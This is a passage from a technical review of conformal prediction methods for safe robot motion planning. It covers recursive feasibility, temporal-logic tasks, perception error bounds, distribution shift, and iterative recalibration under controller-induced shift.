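The main gap in the theory is that the guarantee for replanning assumes the planner finds a valid plan at every step, and nothing ensures this. If a pedestrian turns, for example, the new forecast may put a circle across the robot's route when the robot is too close or too fast to avoid it. Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, meaning that if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. With fixed obstacles, they can ensure it by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the robot can stay safe. Here the constraints depend on future forecasts, and the tutorial leaves a full solution as an open problem. Letting the planner violate the constraint for a penalty, as in the CARLA study, keeps the robot moving, but the guarantee doesn't hold for any step at which the planner does so.

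Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, solve the problem for a planner that always plans to the end of the task. For each future step, their planner keeps every region it has computed for that step since the start. They calibrate all these regions together, so that with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them contains the true position. A planned position is then safe if it keeps the required distance from at least one of the regions for that step, so the planner enforces only the least restrictive one.

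The rest of the previous plan therefore remains valid. It kept its distance from a region that the planner still has, and new regions can only add to the permitted positions. By induction, if a valid plan exists at time 0, one exists at every later time.

In return, the engineer has to bound the error of every forecast for every future step, not just the one-step errors. For T = 20, that is 210 errors per recording instead of 20. Stamouli and colleagues use a single normalized maximum over all of them, which avoids dividing δ by 210, and in their simulations the regions were tighter than those from the δ/T method. The result still requires a first plan that reaches the end of the task using only the forecasts from time 0, which was impossible in the CARLA study.

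### Tasks in temporal logic

A minimum distance requirement applies to each moment separately. Other tasks link different moments, such as "return to this person every ten seconds, and go to her at once if she enters a forbidden area". The engineer can write such a task in signal temporal logic, and the planner turns it into constraints on binary variables.

Each condition has one such variable for each step. For past steps, the observations determine the variable's value. For a future step, the variable can be 1 only if the condition holds at every point of the region around the forecast, and 0 only if the condition fails at every point. Further constraints combine the variables as the specification combines the conditions. For example, the variable for "A and B" is 1 exactly when the variables for A and B are both 1. The planner then searches for controls that make the variable for the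 whole specification 1. If it finds them, the run meets the specification whenever the true positions lie in the regions around their forecasts.

Under this encoding, the condition "the person is in the forbidden area" can be neither 1 nor 0 if the region around her forecast position straddles the area's edge. The robot can't change where she walks, so no plan exists until a more precise forecast arrives. The encoding has a strict rule for 0 because specifications can contain "not", which swaps 0 and 1. If an engineer first rewrites the specification without "not", as the interpretable monitor requires, that rule can be dropped, and the planner will then treat the person as possibly inside the area.

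The guarantee also holds with replanning, again assuming a plan exists at every step. For these tasks, the guarantee depends mostly on that assumption. At the last step, the robot has observed everything except the final positions, so if it still has a valid plan, only one forecast can be wrong. Lindemann, Deshmukh and their coauthors call feasibility "more delicate" here than for distance constraints and refer readers to the original paper. They also describe a version that maximizes the performance function instead of only keeping it positive. The resulting plans have more margin but take longer to compute.

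### Errors in the robot's own perception

So far, all positions have been known exactly. In practice, the robot often has to estimate them from camera images with a neural network, and the controller then needs a bound on the estimation error. A bound computed from recorded runs may not hold in new ones, because the bound affects the robot's route and the route determines what the camera sees. The new images may be harder to interpret than the recorded ones.

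The tutorial's answer is to calibrate by position instead of by run. The engineer lays a grid over the possible states, so that every state is within a distance ε of a grid point. At each grid point she takes K images, which differ only in their sensor noise, and computes a limit on the estimation error there. For a state z between grid points, she compares it with the nearest grid point under the same noise. Suppose that the image changes by at most L₁ per unit of state and the estimate by at most L₂ per unit of image. Moving from the grid point to z then changes the estimate by at most L₁L₂ε and the true state by at most ε, so the error at z is at most

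(largest limit at any grid point) + (L₁L₂ + 1)·ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any fixed state, regardless of the route that led there. It applies to a single image, however, so for a run of T images the engineer needs a further correction, such as using δ/T.

This approach requires a lot of data. With 20 values for each of three coordinates, the grid has 8,000 points. Setting δ = 0.05 requires at least 19 images per point, so the engineer needs at least 152,000 images with known true states. A fourth coordinate raises this to about 3 million. L₁ is also hard to establish for a camera, because the image can change abruptly when an object comes into view. The tutorial lists perception bounds that need less data among its open problems.

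The state-dependent limits from the previous section, one for each region of states, need far fewer measurements because they come from recorded runs. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) introduced them. For each run and region, the score is the largest perception error while the system is in that region. The method calibrates each of the M regions with failure probability δ/M, so by Boole's inequality all the limits hold throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ. Using more regions separates easy states from hard ones more finely, but it also reduces δ/M, which raises each limit. With δ = 0.05 and five regions, calibration needs at least 99 runs. An optimization program chooses the region boundaries, giving more weight to states that the system visits often and, in one version, to errors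 early in a run, which have longer to accumulate.

The later version by Geng and colleagues also lets the regions have unequal shares of δ. A region with large errors can get a larger share, which lowers its limit, and taking that share from a region with small errors raises that region's limit only slightly. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates, chooses the shares together with the boundaries.

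Both versions are tools for verification and require all the runs to come from the controller under test. If an engineer uses the limits to improve that controller, the new one will pass through each region differently, perhaps faster or closer to its edge, so the old limits may no longer hold.

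## When the data change: distribution shift and feedback from the controller

Old calibration data can stop being representative because the environment changes or because the controller does. An engineer may calibrate in a simulator and deploy on a real road, or calibrate in dry weather and deploy in snow. These shifts would happen with any controller. A policy-induced shift is one that the controller causes, as when a car starts to brake later at crossings and pedestrians hesitate or hurry in ways that the old recordings may not contain. Lindemann, Deshmukh and their coauthors list both kinds of shift among their open problems.

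Replanning at every step does not remove a policy-induced shift. The forecasts are updated at each step, but the radius around each one still comes from recordings of people reacting to a different robot, or to none. If people react to the robot, the forecast errors can exceed any in the recordings, and the tutorial's guarantees for planning once and for replanning no longer apply.

### Three ways to allow for a shift

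Robust conformal prediction requires a known limit ε on the distance between the old distribution and the new one. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. With this distance, a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ + ε under the old distribution holds with probability at least 1 − δ under the new one. The engineer therefore raises the level by ε and uses the score at rank ⌈(K+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉. The tutorial gives a more general correction for a family of distances, which reduces to this rule for total variation.

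If δ is no larger than ε, the bound is infinite no matter how much data she has. A total variation distance of ε means that a fraction ε of the new runs could be arbitrarily bad, and calibrating on the old runs can't rule that out.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the correction on the F-16 monitors. They calibrated on 700 flights with the original starting conditions, then tested on flights that started on average two feet lower and one foot per second faster, each a change of a fifth of a standard deviation. They estimated a total variation distance of 0.129 from samples. The exact distance between the two normal distributions of starting conditions is 0.112, so the estimate was conservative.

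They set δ to 0.2, up from 0.05 in the original test. The level is then 0.929, or about 0.93 after the usual correction for sample size, and the bound is the 652nd smallest score instead of the 561st. With δ at 0.05, the level would be 1.079 and the bound would be infinite. Even with this slight shift, the method can't give a finite bound for any failure probability below about 13%.

The ordinary accurate monitor's bound held in fewer than 80% of the shifted flights, while the robust version's bound held in more than 80%. For the interpretable monitor, both versions' bounds held in more than 80% because its worst-case calculations already made them conservative.

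The tutorial suggests estimating ε from data or treating it as a tuning parameter. Estimating it requires runs from the new setting, and an engineer with enough of those could calibrate on them directly. Treating it as a tuning parameter sets how large a shift the bound allows for, but gives no evidence that the real shift is smaller. Total variation is also a harsh measure for simulators, because if the simulated physics is slightly off, every real run may differ a little from every simulated one, and the distance can then reach its maximum of 1. The tutorial mentions versions based on other distances, such as Wasserstein, which stay small when every run changes only a little.

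Weighted conformal prediction deals with a narrower problem, in which the mix of inputs changes but the errors for any given input do not. Suppose that 10% of the calibration runs but 50% of the new ones take place in fog. Each foggy run should then have a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each clear run 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In general, the weight of an input u is

w(u) = (density of u in use) / (density of u in calibration).

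*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula. The engineer adds the K calibration weights and the weight of the new input, then divides each weight by the total. Each calibration score gets the resulting share, and the new input's share goes to a score of infinity. C is the smallest score at which the shares, added from the lowest score up, reach 1 − δ.

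The August 2025 preprint of the tutorial inverts the ratio, which would give foggy runs a weight of 0.2 and clear runs a weight of 1.8. It also shows the weights multiplying the scores, when they should only determine how much each score counts.

Weighting reduces the effective number of calibration runs. With 100 calibration runs, 10 of them in fog, and δ = 0.05, the weighted bound for a new foggy run is the largest of the 100 scores, while the unweighted bound is the 96th smallest. If fog rose to 60% of new runs, the weighted bound would be infinite. The engineer also has to know the density ratio. For camera images she can only estimate it, so the accuracy of her estimate limits the guarantee.

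Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. It follows a stream of errors and adjusts the failure probability after each one:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its bound and 0 if not, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers δₜ and widens the next region, while a hit narrows it slightly. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the share of misses is

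δ + (δ₁ − δ_{T+1})/(γT).

Since δₜ cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1, this share approaches δ in the long run.

But the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, and a single miss can be enough for a collision. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a run of 900 hits raises δₜ from 0.05 to 0.5. If the traffic then changed abruptly, the region could miss 53 times in a row before δₜ fell below zero and the region became infinite. The miss rate over all 953 steps would still be 5.6%, close to the 5% target.

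### How a calibrated margin can make a system unsafe

A policy-induced shift is harder to handle because the engineer needs the safety margin to design the controller but cannot measure the shift until the controller is running. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The safety radius around a pedestrian's forecast path determines the car's plan, the plan affects how the pedestrian walks, and how she walks determines the radius the car needs.

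The same circle arises when the uncertainty lies in the engineer's model of her own machine. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, construct an example in which a correctly calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe in every run. The system has one coordinate x and is safe while x ≥ 0. In the engineer's model, x changes at a rate equal to the control u. In reality the rate is

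ẋ = −(1 + x)u,

so the model has the direction wrong. The size of the model error is (2 + x) times the size of u. Each run starts at a random point between 0 and 1 and lasts for 2 units of time.

The engineer calibrates with a constant control of −0.3. Under this control x grows, so every run is safe, and the model error is largest at the end of each run. With unlimited data, the 90% bound on that largest error is 0.3 × (1 + 1.9e^0.6), or about 1.34.

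She now adds a safety filter based on a control barrier function (the "CBF" of the title). Such a filter changes the control as little as possible while preventing the system from approaching the edge of the safe set too fast. To allow for a model error of 1.34, the filter in this example requires

u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x.

For x between 0 and 1, this means a control of at least 0.84, so the filter replaces −0.3 with a stronger push in the opposite direction. That push moves x away from the edge in the model, but in reality x falls at a rate of at least 1.34, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.75 units of time. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, nearly twice the calibrated bound, because it grows with the control and the filter has made the control stronger.

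Few engineers would use a model with the wrong sign, but filters that make the control stronger than it was during calibration are common. Robust conformal prediction would help if the engineer had a bound on the shift for every controller she might choose. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind require exact knowledge of the set of possible distributions. One of their examples is the planning method in *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and colleagues, 2026), which combines robust conformal prediction with generative models.

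### Updating the controller in episodes

The remedy in both papers is to change the controller in steps and to enlarge the margin at each step by as much as the change could matter. In the 2025 version, a robot plans its whole route before each run, among people who react to it:

1. Start with a radius large enough for the first plan to be safe.
2. Run the current plan many times and record how people move.
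3. Compute a bound q on the forecast error from these recordings, with a calibration-conditional guarantee.
4. Add the most by which the next change of plan could increase the error. The sum is the new radius.
5. Make a new plan with this radius, and repeat from step 2.

For step 4, suppose that changing the control by at most d at every step moves nobody by more than S·d from where they would otherwise have been. The forecast error then grows by at most S·d, so the new radius must be at least q + S·d. But d depends on the new plan, and therefore on the new radius. The engineer can search numerically for the smallest radius that satisfies the condition. If she knows that the plan changes by at most M per unit of radius, she can instead set κ = S·M and solve

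r_new = q + κ·|r_new − r|,

where r is the current radius. When q is below r, the solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). When q is above r, it is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be less than 1.

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the radius r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. Reducing r to 1.31 metres in one step would have ignored the possibility that the other aircraft behave differently when the robot flies closer to them.

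If a plan exists for the new radius, then with probability at least 1 − β over the recordings, that plan is safe in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs. This guarantee holds for each episode separately. With β = 0.05, Boole's inequality gives no assurance that the bounds from 20 episodes all hold, so an engineer who expects many updates needs a much smaller β.

S is the weakest part of the argument. The 2025 paper derives it from Lipschitz constants, which limit how strongly each person's next position depends on everyone's current positions and on the robot's control. Nobody knows these constants for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let the engineer estimate S from data, but the estimate can be wrong. S can also grow exponentially with the length of the run. If a difference between two runs can grow by 10% at each step, it can grow 117-fold over 50 steps.

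Human decisions also change abruptly. If a pedestrian crosses when a car approaches at 30 km/h or less and waits at any higher speed, no finite Lipschitz constant describes her behaviour. The paper uses a pedestrian's decision to cross as an example of the reactions it is meant to cover.

The first radius has to be safe before any data are available. The 2025 paper suggests choosing one large enough for any plan the robot might make. The 2026 version, which covers errors in the engineer's own model, does not need a safe starting controller, but its guarantee begins only with the second episode. The first runs may have to take place in a simulator, which reintroduces distribution shift that the controller does not cause.

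Both papers prove that, apart from sampling error, the margin converges if κ is below 1/3. If q is never off by more than c, the margin ends up within c/(1 − 3κ) of its ideal value, or within 10c when κ = 0.3. In the quadcopter test, κ was 0.6, above the 1/3 limit, but the radius still settled.

The direction of the updates explains why. In the proof, each update multiplies the distance to the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only for κ < 1/3. That factor is needed only when the radius has to grow; when it shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ < 1, and without sampling error the radius never falls below its final value. Starting with a large radius therefore helps with convergence as well as safety.

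### What the experiments found

In the first test of the 2025 paper, a simulated car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction that the forecasts left out by design. Each episode had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90% coverage. The paper's method settled on a radius of about 0.78, and its coverage stayed at the target throughout. Two simpler rules that did not recalibrate used a radius of about 0.54, and their regions contained the pedestrian's whole path in almost no runs. A third rule recalibrated after every episode but did not enlarge the radius for the change of plan. Its coverage also dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes, then recovered once the radius stopped changing.

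The quadcopter test involved five other aircraft. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1.02 by the fifth update, and the robot's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. No collisions occurred under any rule, even those that ignored the shift, so the test shows a gain in efficiency but not in safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions alongside similar aircraft, so their behaviour hardly depended on the robot's plan.

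The quadcopter test also combines the bounds for its five aircraft in a questionable way. It computes a 90% bound for each aircraft and uses the largest, "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents". By Boole's inequality, five separate 90% bounds guarantee only 50% coverage for all the aircraft together. The tutorial's method for several pedestrians avoids this problem by taking the largest error in each run before calibrating. Coverage in the test still stayed above 90%. With 200 runs per episode, the Hoeffding correction had already raised each bound to the 198th smallest error.

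The 2026 paper tested its version on an inverted pendulum and on a point moving through a maze of 17 round obstacles. On the pendulum, a controller with no margin failed to stabilize the system, but a margin calibrated once worked about as well as the episodic method. In the maze, where the target was again 90%, the results differed more:

| Rule | Share of maze runs with model error within the margin |
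|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate, no allowance for the change of controller | 87.2% |
| Episodic method | 99.8% |

All three rules kept every maze run safe, so there were no collisions even when the model error exceeded its bound. The 99.8% is far above the target, and much of the excess probably comes from the Hoeffding correction, since these bounds also used the 198th of 200 scores. An exact calculation with the beta distribution would allow them to use about the 188th.

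### Recalibrating until the bound settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a simpler loop. They first calibrate on data from a planner with no safety margin. They then add the resulting margin, collect new data with the new planner, and repeat until the margin stops changing, smoothing it from one round to the next. At that point the planner produces the same behaviour it was calibrated on, so the ordinary guarantee applies. In simulations with two and three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal prediction methods.

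Until the loop settles, each bound is valid only for the behaviour that the previous planner produced. Without the smoothing, the loop matches the third rule in the car test, which lost nearly all its coverage in the early episodes. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real road the episodic method's guarantee for every update justifies its larger margins. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also studies how much a policy update changes the distribution. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call it "adjacent in spirit" to their own work.

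Binny and Dixit prove that their loop converges if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1. The first is how strongly the distribution of behaviour changes with the margin, and the second is how strongly the margin changes with the distribution. They measure changes in the distribution by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance runs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They argue that the second sensitivity is at most 1 under mild assumptions.

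That is doubtful for a bound that depends on rare errors. Suppose a forecast is exact in 95.5% of runs and off by 10 metres in the rest. The 95% bound is zero. If the share of exact forecasts falls to 94.5%, the bound jumps to 10 metres, although the average error has grown by only 0.1 metres. The episodic method avoids this problem by limiting the change in every run, since a bound cannot move by more than the largest change in any score. But this requires Lipschitz constants for the people around the robot.
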